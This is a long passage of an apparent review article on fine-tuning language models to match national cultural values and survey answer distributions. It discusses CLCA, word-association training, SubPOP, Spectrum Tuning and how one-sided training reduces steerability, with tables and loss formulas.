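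The effect of adding narratives suggests that much of this variation doesn't reflect changes in knowledge. After training on all three sources, Llama scored 52.6, well above its score before any training. Notes on Egyptian manners can't have taught it biology or mathematics, so it probably got better at answering in the expected format.

Training on NormAd alone instead lowered Llama's score to 19.6 and Gemma's to 8.1. But 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid, meaning the scoring program couldn't find a letter from A to D in them, so the models may have known as much as before.

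Survey training produced no invalid MMLU answers, so something else must explain its smaller effect. The model may have forgotten some knowledge, but the test seems to underestimate even the untrained model. In the CultureSPA experiments, the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 67.6 on MMLU and lost nothing after training. The two studies may have scored MMLU differently, but a gap of more than 20 points between their scores makes a loss of 2.6 points hard to interpret. Adilazuarda and colleagues give no untrained MMLU scores for Gemma and Qwen, so it is unknown whether survey training made those models lose any knowledge.

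### Conversations with annotated intentions

Surveys record values that people state. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych instead wanted a model to pick up values from behaviour, as children are thought to do when they imitate adults and receive instruction. Their method is called Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation (CLCA). It covers China, Germany, Britain, Mexico and Japan, and works as follows:

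1. GPT-4 adapts existing social scenarios to each culture, for example by moving a scene from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Further scenarios come from collections of social norms. Each has a setting, two characters, and a private goal for each character.
2. Llama-3.1-70B plays both characters.
3. GPT-4 judges the conversations for quality and cultural fit, and the program discards bad ones. Between 69 (Japan) and 143 (Britain) remain per culture, 509 in all.
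4. A model writes down the intention behind each turn and, where it is confident, how the culture's expectations shaped it.

In one Chinese conversation, a tourist in a shopping mall asks a security guard where the restroom is. The guard gives directions and then offers to escort him. The annotation attributes the offer to respect and courtesy, which are expected in Chinese culture, especially toward an older person. Depending on the culture, 30% to 53% of the intentions have a cultural explanation like this.

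Smaller models then learn from this material to continue each conversation, once as each of the two characters, and to write the intention behind a turn without playing a character.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 44 WVS questions about social values, norms and stereotypes. Each prompt gave the model the age, sex, education, job and other details of a real respondent, using 1,000 respondents per country. The divergence in the table measures how far the distribution of the model's answers is from the distribution of real answers, with 0 for a perfect match. Accuracy is the percentage of the model's answers that match those of the individual respondent.

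| Model | Divergence, untrained | Divergence, CLCA | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, CLCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | 31.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | 32.1 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | 32.7 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | 32.7 | 33.7 |

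Six of the seven models improved, two of them very slightly. Qwen2.5-7B, by far the best before training, got a little worse but still scored higher than the other trained models, so CLCA may mostly help models that start out weaker. When Liu and colleagues translated the questions into each country's language, Qwen2.5-7B did gain 1.4 points of accuracy.

The controls are the best part of this study. Almost any further training changes a model's answers, so Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on other material in the same format:

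| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.590 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 |
| Factual conversations based on Wikipedia | 0.601 |
| Role-played conversations about food, festivals and the like | 0.613 |
| Intentions only | 0.604 |
| Social conversations only | 0.570 |
| Social conversations and intentions, unfiltered | 0.564 |
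| Social conversations and intentions | 0.511 |

Training on conversations about mathematics produced about a fifth of CLCA's improvement, and training on facts about the culture produced none. Because the divergence measure counts a refusal as a wrong answer, a model could improve just by becoming more willing to play a character. The role-played conversations about food and festivals control for this because they also trained the model to play characters, and they didn't help.

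The social conversations evidently help, though perhaps not because of their cultural content. Liu and colleagues asked two people from each culture to check the annotated intentions in five conversations. They accepted 92% of the cultural explanations for Japan but only 61% for Germany. Yet Llama-3.1-8B improved most for Germany, by 0.178, and by only 0.070 for Japan. The sample is tiny, but if accurate cultural content drove the gains, one would expect a larger gain for Japan than for Germany. Swapping the country labels on the Japanese and German conversations would test this directly.

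The teacher model matters too. With data from Qwen2.5-32B instead of Llama-3.1-70B, the divergence fell only to 0.562. That run also had fewer conversations left after filtering, so the teacher's quality and the amount of data both changed. Real conversations would avoid having one model imitate another's idea of a culture, but they are hard to assign to countries. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* drew on a large log of real chats with 25 models and had to sample them by language, because the log doesn't record where users live.

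### Word associations from native speakers

Word associations are even further from survey answers. In a word-association test, people see a cue and write the first words that come to mind. For "red", Americans offer "danger" or "stop", while Chinese people offer words for happiness, celebration or luck. Liu, Shrestha and Huang (2025), in *ALIGN*, a separate project, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on such answers to find out whether associations carry a culture's values with them. (Another group, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used word associations mainly to test cultural bias and to steer a model's internal representations.)

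The data come from Small World of Words, a project that has collected word associations in many languages. The Mandarin part has about 10,000 cues and 2 million responses from 40,000 people in mainland China. The English part is larger, but the researchers kept only responses from native speakers from the United States.

They trained separate models for the two countries and compared two training tasks. In the first, the model learns through SFT to list a cue's associations, starting with the most common. In the second, it ranks a shuffled list of a cue's associations by how often people gave them. This task uses PPO, the reinforcement learning method from the PAlign comparison, to reward rankings that correlate with the real one.

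The first two rows of the table show what share of the model's first five words matched people's top associations, for cue words that were not in its training data. The last two rows show the distance between the model's answers and people's answers to 221 WVS questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, SFT | Llama, PPO | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, PPO |
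|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American associations | 0.754 | 0.875 | – | 0.633 | 0.761 | – |
| Chinese associations | 0.260 | 0.689 | – | 0.481 | 0.689 | – |
| Distance from American survey answers | 0.324 | 0.392 | 0.288 | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.353 |
| Distance from Chinese survey answers | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.334 | 0.415 | 0.325 | 0.374 |

The word associations clearly improved after training, and their emotional tone became more human. For "Halloween", Llama listed monsters, skeletons and spiders before this training, while Americans mention candy, holidays and parties. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), its list included "holiday" and "kid".

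Seven of the eight trained models also moved closer to the target country's survey answers, while Llama after SFT on American associations moved further away. The best result for China, 0.325, about matched that of the untrained Qwen2.5-72B (0.328), a model ten times the size.

The models that learned the associations best were not the ones that improved most on the survey, which suggests that the associations did not carry the values. SFT more than doubled Llama's score on Chinese associations but reduced its survey distance by only 0.038. PPO barely improved Llama's ranking of Chinese associations (its correlation with the real ranking rose from 0.211 to 0.226) but produced the largest survey gain in the study, 0.125.

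Liu and colleagues also looked at the 50 questions on which Americans and Chinese differ most. Qwen's answers were closer to the Chinese ones on 13 of them before SFT and on 25 after. They describe this as nearly doubling Qwen's alignment with Chinese values, but 25 out of 50 means the model now leans equally toward both countries. For Llama, the number rose from 20 to 24.

A model can also be closer to one country than the other without being accurate. After SFT on American associations, Llama leaned toward the United States on 36 questions, up from 31, but its answers over the full survey moved further from American answers. The same training lowered Qwen's count from 30 to 26.

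Individual questions show a real change in Qwen and a doubtful one in Llama:

| Question | Chinese respondents | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom matters more than equality | 34% | 83%, 33% | 93%, 83% |
| Believes in heaven | 12% | 71%, 18% | 97%, 85% |
| Believes in life after death | 12% | 90%, 36% | 95%, 87% |

Qwen switched its preferred answer to the Chinese majority's on all three. Llama kept its original preference each time but became less certain. When a model is too sure of one answer, lowering its confidence will usually bring its answers closer to those of any divided population, so Llama's change could have little to do with China.

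Even in Qwen, it is unclear how learning word associations changes the model's values. After SFT, Qwen became much less likely to say yes when asked about life after death. Liu and colleagues suggest that Chinese speakers' associations of "death" with reincarnation and new life helped the model answer this question, but those associations should have made it more likely to say yes. SFT improved Qwen's answers on religion, ethics, politics, social trust and safety, and slightly worsened them on economic values and corruption.

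The study has no equivalent of CLCA's mathematics control. All the Chinese training and testing was in Mandarin, so some of the gain could come from practice in Mandarin. Training on Mandarin text without cultural content would have shown how much. The model also received the test questions with no instruction to answer as a Chinese person, so the results are evidence that training can change a model's default answers, not that it makes the model more steerable.

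### What a gain on survey questions means

When a model is trained on survey answers, even a gain on held-out questions is hard to interpret. Ziaei, for example, split 21 WVS questions into training and test sets, but a model that has learned how Egyptians answer one question about gender roles can more easily predict their answer to another.

A gain is better evidence that training changed something general when the training data contained no survey answers, because the model can't have copied them. This is the main attraction of conversations and word associations.

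This doesn't prove that the values came from the new data, however. Llama-3.1-70B was probably trained on a good deal of text about national attitudes, and its instructions for the CLCA conversations described each culture in terms based on Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map. For instance, they described Chinese culture as "highly hierarchical" and Japanese culture as extremely secular. The map is based on WVS data, so a summary of the survey entered the training process, though no individual answers did. Word associations don't have this problem, because people wrote them without any survey in mind. But a model's earlier training may already have included what Chinese people tend to believe, and training on Chinese word associations may only make it more likely to use that information.

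The gains can't be ranked across the three studies, even though all of them trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Conversations helped Llama but not Qwen, while SFT on Chinese associations helped Qwen more than Llama. On Chinese values, Qwen got slightly worse with conversations and much better with associations, but the tests differed. The conversation test used English, 44 questions and detailed personas, while the association test used Mandarin, 221 questions and no personas. The amounts of training data differed even more, from about a hundred conversations per culture to millions of associations.

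A fair comparison would hold the model, the amount of text and the test prompt constant and vary only the source. *The Culture Within* (2026) comes closer to this. One teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes all the target answers, while the trained model's prompt contains the country's name alone, evidence about its values, a documented norm, or a false norm that the answer has to correct. The false norm is useful because a model that merely repeats what its prompt says about a culture would fail on it.

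## Training a model to reproduce the spread of answers in a population

Several of the methods described so far train a model to give a country's majority answer. Like CultureSPA's alignment score, they ignore disagreement within the country. Suppose that in one country 55% of people agree with a statement and 45% disagree, while in another 95% agree and 5% disagree. These methods would train the model to answer "agree" for both, although people in the first country disagree nine times as often.

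The alternative is distributional alignment, or matching the spread of a population's answers. Researchers often measure it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options, with $M$ the average of the two, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i}$$

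The second formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as $M$ becomes a worse prediction of answers drawn from $P$. JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Jensen-Shannon similarity is 1 minus the JSD.

For a model that always agrees, $P = (1, 0)$. The first country has $Q = (0.55, 0.45)$, so the average of the two distributions is $M = (0.775, 0.225)$. The two KL terms are 0.368 and 0.178, so the divergence is 0.273 and the similarity is 0.73. The table gives the similarities for this model and three others.

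| Model's answers (agree/disagree) | First country (55/45) | Second country (95/5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 for both | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 55/45 for both | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 75/25 for both | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 55/45 for the first, 95/5 for the second | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that answers 75/25 whichever of the two countries the prompt names still has an average similarity of about 0.95. High similarity is therefore weak evidence of steerability unless the researchers also check that the model's answers change correctly from one country to the next.

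Some papers take the square root of the divergence first, which gives the Jensen-Shannon distance and lower similarities. The model that always agrees would then score 0.48 for the first country and 0.84 for the second. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses the divergence, while Shi and colleagues used the distance to test their CultureBank models. Both are abbreviated JSD, so scores from different papers often aren't comparable.

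### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset that made this kind of comparison common. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, with the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. For each question, the researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options with a country's shares. They score similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, averaged over the questions. The dataset is still in use, and *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* lists it beside the WVS as a source of survey-based training data.

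Durmus and colleagues tested one chat model from Anthropic. Its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model gave answers most similar to those of people in that country.

A model's answers can still be far off when it is asked to answer as someone from a particular country. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable", but by default the model gave that option a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave it 73.9%, which is even further from the Russian figure. About 31% of Americans also chose this option, so the model produced a Russian stereotype on a point where the two countries hardly differ.

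### SubPOP: training on the shares themselves

If a prompt can't produce the right spread, one can train the model on the spread directly. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) does this for groups within the United States. Its dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and 133 test questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. It records how each group's answers divide among the options for 22 groups, such as Southerners, Hindus or people earning under \$30,000, which gives about 70,000 pairs of a group and a distribution.

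The prompt names the group and asks the question, and the model assigns a probability to each option letter. Training with LoRA minimises the KL divergence from the human distribution $p_H$ to the model's distribution $p_\theta$, averaged over questions $q$ and groups $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_H(\cdot \mid q,g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,g)\big)\right]$$

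This loss is large when the model gives a low probability to an option that many people choose. For the country that splits 55/45, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 1.39 if the model gives "agree" a probability of 99%, 0.09 at 75%, and 0 at 55%.

Suh and colleagues evaluate success with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between options and how far. Unlike Jensen-Shannon similarity, it accounts for the order of the options, so confusing "very likely" with "somewhat likely" is a smaller error than confusing it with "very unlikely". The table compares the best prompting result with the result after training. OpinionQA is an existing set of about 500 contentious Pew questions, some on topics missing from the training data.

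| Test and method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, trained | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, best prompt | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, trained | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

On OpinionQA, answering at random would score 0.178 and resampling the real respondents gives about 0.031, so the trained models are still some way from the best possible result. The paper reports an improvement of 32% to 46%, but the scores in the table imply 32% to 40%. Either range is a large gain on new questions, and the gain holds on a survey from another institution.

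In experiments by Suh and colleagues, most of the benefit of training came from showing the model how people within each group disagree. When they trained Llama-2-7B with only each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA fell only from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the full distribution of answers to the same questions lowered it to 0.106. Repeating each question up to 100 times, with answers in the right proportions, worked almost as well (0.107) but needed far more computation.

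The researchers also checked whether the model was responding to the group in the prompt or just getting better at predicting Americans in general. They compared its answers for one group with the real answers of every other group. Among people, disagreement grows with the difference in education. The trained model reproduced this pattern across six education levels, although it had trained on only two of them, and the untrained model did not. Predictions for age groups, none of which were in the training data, improved about as much as those for the groups that were. This is better evidence of steerability than most studies of national cultures provide, though it concerns groups within one country, answering in English.

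### National distributions, and a test with the wrong country

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same loss on WVS data. In a typical example, the model predicts how someone from Andorra would answer a question about interest in politics, and the target is the Andorran result: 15% very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. They trained on 46 countries and 150 questions, then tested on new countries (including eight in Africa), new questions, and combinations of the two.

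For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average similarity rose from 0.613 with a prompt alone to 0.823 after training. How good 0.823 is depends on whether similarity was calculated from the divergence or the distance. Cao and colleagues say they used the divergence, which would make the typical error about as large as mistaking the 95/5 country for the 55/45 one. However, they cite Durmus and colleagues for the measure, who used the distance. If they did too, the typical error would be smaller, about as large as answering 75/25 for the country that splits 55/45.

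The trained model did better on new countries than on new questions, scoring 0.88 to 0.89 on new countries when it had already seen the questions and about 0.78 on new questions. Seeing how 46 countries answered a question evidently helps the model predict how another, such as Kenya, will answer it. The pretrained (base) version of the same model started at 0.765 and gained about 0.09 on questions it had seen, but only 0.01 to 0.02 on new ones. Much of the assistant version's larger gain may therefore have come from undoing the overconfidence caused by its earlier training.

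A control experiment supports this reading. Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one and scored the answers against the original country. If the model relied heavily on the country's name, its score should have dropped sharply. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell only from 0.823 to 0.786, so more than four fifths of the improvement over prompting remained. Across the seven models they trained, between 47% and 90% of the improvement remained.

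Training did make the models more sensitive to the country. Swapping countries lowered the trained models' scores by 0.026 on average and the untrained models' scores by 0.005. (The paper reports an average drop of 16.7% for the trained models, but its published scores imply about 3%.) The trained models' answers still varied less between countries than people's answers do, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's varied less after training than before. The gains carried over to Pew questions from a separate survey, where similarity rose from about 0.61 to 0.76. The method clearly improves predictions of how people answer surveys, but only a modest part of the improvement comes from greater sensitivity to the country.

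### Training on individual answers can still lose the spread

Two 2026 studies found that SFT on individual people's answers made models' answers less varied, even though it should preserve the spread. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on answers from 20 respondents in each of up to 14 countries. Fine-tuning improved the models' match with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But a score for how much answers differ between people from different countries was between 17 and 32 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for real people. The fine-tuned models mostly gave the same answer for everybody, using little more than one option per question, while people used 3.6 on average.

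Ziaei found the same tendency with detailed profiles of individual WVS respondents, and measured it by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers. The most accurate model, which had 70 billion parameters and which Ziaei fine-tuned with DPO, chose the respondent's own answer 57.9% of the time, but its answers had only half the standard deviation of people's. The ratio was 11% for Nigeria and 70% to 87% for Western countries.

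Part of this follows from what the score rewards. If 55% of people agree and 45% disagree, and nothing in their profiles shows who does which, the best guess for each person is "agree", so the guesses for 100 people split 100/0. A model whose probabilities matched the 55/45 split could still produce this result. Ziaei tested this by drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. The spread rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, so DPO had made the probabilities themselves too extreme.

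Rewarding a better distribution didn't solve the problem either. In a reinforcement learning run on Qwen 3.5 9B with such a reward, accuracy rose by 9 points but the spread of answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21. A pretrained Llama 3.1 70B with no fine-tuning came closer to the human distributions than any of the fine-tuned models, though its answers varied somewhat too much.

### Spectrum Tuning

This suggests starting from a pretrained model and teaching it to follow descriptions without making it overconfident. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, developed a method for this. (Sorensen also led the earlier work that defined steerable and distributional pluralism.) It has three aims:

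- in-context steerability, or changing the answers to fit new information in the prompt, such as examples of one person's opinions;
- output coverage, or being able to produce the whole range of valid answers;
- distributional alignment.

The training data, Spectrum Suite, combine more than 40 sources into over 90 tasks, none of which has a single correct answer. Many tasks consist of one person's opinions, ratings or preferences between chatbot replies, some of them from the Community Alignment dataset. Others are unrelated to values, such as lists of baby names, draws from a shuffled deck of cards and tosses of a biased coin.

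Each training example starts with a description of the task, $z$, followed by a series of outputs $y_k$ in random order. Some tasks also have an input $x_k$ before each output, such as a survey question. The model learns only to predict the outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log p_\theta\left(y_k \mid z, (x_1,y_1), \ldots, (x_{k-1},y_{k-1}), x_k\right)$$

When the model predicts a woman's answers to a series of survey questions, it starts with only a description of her and the first question, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often people like her give each answer. By the tenth question, it can use her nine earlier answers to narrow its prediction. Training omits the description a fifth of the time so that the model has to learn from the earlier answers alone.

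Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to pretrained versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the resulting models with the originals and with the developers' instruction-tuned versions, which were trained as assistants. The test tasks came from sources outside the training data. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
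|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability: prediction loss, relative (lower is better) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| Steerability: accuracy, relative | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Coverage: different valid answers in 100 tries, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Coverage: the same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Distributional alignment: Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

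The largest improvement was in coverage. When the prompt contained only a description, pretrained models often gave invalid answers, while the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen repeated the same few valid ones. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning gave valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those were distinct. When the prompt included examples, their advantage over the pretrained models was much smaller.

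Spectrum Tuning improved distributional alignment modestly. In 21 comparisons with pretrained models, it did better in 10, about the same in 10 and worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, and stayed about the same for Qwen. The instruction-tuned versions had divergences between 0.163 and 0.274. Sorensen and colleagues write that instruction tuning increased the divergence on every task, but their results include one exception, where the instruction-tuned Llama did better than the pretrained one at simulating draws from an urn.

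Spectrum Tuning hardly improved steerability when measured by how often the model's most probable answer was correct. When predicting individual WVS respondents' answers from their other answers, Gemma was right 42.6% of the time after Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% when pretrained and 40.4% when instruction-tuned. The difference in confidence was larger, as the gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy averaged 22 percentage points for the instruction-tuned version and less than one point after Spectrum Tuning. Across the whole suite, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7, although it usually helped or made no difference on ordinary tests of ability.

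The kind of training data seems to matter. Training in the same format on tasks with correct answers left the models with a divergence of 0.111, worse than with no training, while training on an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite gave 0.086. Models trained with this method are worse chatbots than the instruction-tuned ones, and they try to follow any description, however harmful. The study did not test models above 14 billion parameters.

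### Where matching a population and steering come apart

When a user asks for the perspective of a whole population, matching that population's distribution of answers is a good test of steering. Someone piloting a questionnaire for Egypt needs simulated respondents who disagree about as much as Egyptians do. The same ability helps with narrower groups, because a model that can reproduce how opinions differ within a country can shift its answers when the user specifies that the person is young or devout.

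A model trained to match the spread of answers to each question may not give a user one coherent perspective. Suppose the same 55% of a country's people agree with two related statements, and the other 45% reject both. A model that draws its two answers independently matches both distributions, but 49.5% of the time it agrees with one statement and rejects the other, which nobody in the country does. With ten such statements, it would give a combination of answers that someone in the country holds in only about 0.3% of conversations.

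SubPOP and the national distributions can't correct this, because they record how people divide on each question but not which answers tend to come from the same person. Spectrum Suite contains runs of answers from the same person, so a model can learn how those answers are connected. Mahbub and colleagues found that answers that fitted together made better examples, which suggests that these connections matter.

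A model that matches the population may also contradict itself when a user repeats a question. If a user asks twice for an Egyptian view of the jobs question, the model may support giving men priority the first time and oppose it the second. Stance-distribution matching, a training method from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, does not require such contradictions because it sets the proportions of stances across different prompts rather than across repetitions of the same prompt.

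Wu and Bodhwani treat matching the full distribution as a stronger claim than successful steering, and one that needs a separate test. They also say that when a prompt specifies a role or a value instead of a surveyed group, researchers have to judge faithfulness against evidence suited to that role or value. For example, if a user asks how a devout Egyptian grandmother would see her granddaughter's promotion, the national split on the jobs question is little help in judging the answer, and people who know such women could judge it better.

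## Controlled experiments on what one-sided training does to steerability

Most of the studies described so far tested a model only on the cultures its training covered, so they couldn't show whether it had become worse at taking other perspectives. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained models toward one side of a disagreement about values and checked, at intervals, whether the models could still take the other side when told to.

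Controlled experiments on one-sided training separate two effects. Default collapse means that a model's default answers concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss means that instructions to take a different perspective work less well. A narrow default can be harmless, as when an assistant suggests recipes with meat until the user says they are vegan, but it causes harm when the assistant can no longer switch.

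### Two-option questions from CDEval

The questions come from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the two-option test based on Hofstede's six dimensions. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, one for each end, or pole, of a dimension. One question on uncertainty avoidance asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked and revised them. The questions cover seven domains: family, education, work, wellness, lifestyle, arts and science.

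This two-option format suits a controlled experiment because neither answer is wrong and the same pole recurs across many topics. However, it can exaggerate how strongly a model leans. When Wang and colleagues put 60 of the questions to GPT-4 without the two options, about five sixths of its answers were balanced between the poles.

Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model toward each pole of each dimension, for 12 runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Each run made three passes over 219 to 254 questions, with the answer options shown in both orders. The researchers held out all questions about work and family and a third of the rest for testing, a total of 1,536 out of 2,953. They ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

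The training prompts told the model to answer from the perspective it would normally take and not to assume a nationality. Nothing in the training taught it to disregard an instruction, so any loss of steerability is a side effect.

### A test that requires both answers

To measure steerability, Dierking and colleagues ask each question under two opposing instructions, such as to put predictability first and to put flexibility first. The question counts as steerable only if the model prefers the action that matches the instruction both times. They average each action's probability when it is option A and when it is option B, so that a habit of picking the first option doesn't affect the result.

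Here are some made-up probabilities for the question about the trip:

| Model | "Plan in detail", when told to value predictability | "Leave it open", when told to value flexibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.85 | 0.80 | Steerable |
| After training toward predictability | 0.99 | 0.35 | Not steerable |

After training, the model follows the first instruction better. The second instruction still has a large effect, raising the probability of leaving the trip open from 0.01 to 0.35, but the model still prefers the detailed plan. On this question, a test that used only the first instruction would record an improvement, and one that scored each instruction separately would give the model 50%, but the paired test scores it zero.

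A model that chose at random would pass the paired test on 25% of questions, while a model that always gave the same answer would pass on none. A score near zero therefore suggests that a model's answers are rigid rather than random.

The paired test also has limits as a measure of cultural steering. It scores answers against CDEval's labels, which are not based on surveys of real people. Wu and Bodhwani argue that steering should also work when the instruction is reworded, and should leave answers largely unchanged on questions where the groups barely differ. The paired test checks neither, and the one wording it uses is emphatic, with a warning that an answer inconsistent with the principle is wrong.

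### Defaults changed first, and steerability followed

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions, averaged over the 12 SFT runs. For the free-form rows, Llama answered in its own words, and GPT-5.6-Luna rated its position from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. In the second row, 7 means full agreement with the trained pole. In the third row, Llama was instructed to argue for the opposing pole, and 7 means it did so fully.

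| Measure | Untrained | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable questions (paired test) | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Free-form, told to take the opposing pole | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

By the end of training, the models chose the trained pole on essentially every question, both by default and under either instruction. Most of the loss in steerability came within the first 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through the training data. All 12 runs showed the same pattern, including those that trained against the model's original leaning, where steerability generally fell faster. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also became harder to steer.

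The effects spread to topics outside the training data. In the work and family domains, the final Llama models chose the trained pole 99% of the time and passed the paired test on about 1% of questions. An earlier study, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), found a similar spread between political topics. Llama-2-7B gave right-leaning answers on the economy with a probability of 0.55 after training on right-leaning answers about guns, and less than 0.01 after training on left-leaning ones.

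Free-form steerability declined later and much less than steerability in the paired test. At 1,314 updates, the models almost never chose the opposing option when told to, but their written answers still leaned toward the opposing pole on average. With GPT-4.1 mini, free-form steerability stayed high until the last two measured stages. Much of the collapse in the paired test therefore seems specific to choosing between options, which the models had been trained to do. People mostly talk to chatbots in free text, so the free-form decline from 6.28 to 5.12 is probably a better guide to the practical harm than the paired-test decline from 88% to 0.9%.

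### Failing to recognise an answer and declining to give it

A model might fail the paired test because it can't identify which action fits the requested principle, or because it can identify the action but doesn't choose it. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues added a recognition test. The model reads a description of one pole and picks which of the two actions fits it better. It is told that the question is not about its own preference. The model has to answer correctly for both poles.

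For Llama-3.1, recognition fell from 76% to 11% during SFT. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the matching action, which suggests that it couldn't follow the instruction. On a smaller set, it identified the matching action but still didn't choose it when instructed.

To repair the final Llama models, the researchers then trained them further on recognition questions alone, some describing one pole as the principle and some the other. This raised recognition to 94% and steerability to 95%, above the untrained model's 88%. The models still chose the originally trained pole by default on 90% of questions. The repair worked about equally well in the held-out domains. Free-form steerability, averaged over both instructions, was 6.28 before any training, 5.85 after SFT and 6.63 after the repair.

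The repair had side effects in some runs. In the run trained toward short-term orientation, the default fell to 35%, so the model no longer favoured the trained pole. In the run trained toward cooperation and quality of life, the judge accepted only 21% of the free-form answers as valid.

Dierking and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so practice on one task may simply carry over to the other. Recognition training could also, by itself, break the habit of always choosing the same pole, because each action is the right answer half the time, depending on the principle in the prompt. Training recognition on one dimension and testing steering on another would help show whether the model has regained an understanding of the opposing view or is only responding to the prompt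 again.

Some of their other figures also count against a simple causal explanation. Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised both poles on only 76%. It must therefore have been steerable on at least half of the questions where it failed the recognition test, so passing that test is not required for steering.

A smaller experiment on American survey questions from the Pew Research Center gave similar results. The poles were the majority positions of opposing groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. After SFT toward one group, steerability on political questions fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%, while the default barely changed. Recognition training restored steerability on both datasets, but SFT lowered both recognition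 and steerability only on CDEval.

### How a small reward gap becomes a large majority

SFT with a single target answer pushes that answer's probability toward 1, so default collapse is no surprise. RLHF is subtler, because it has a built-in restraint. It maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model from which training starts. For a response $y$ with reward $r(y)$ and a model $\pi$, the objective is

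$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

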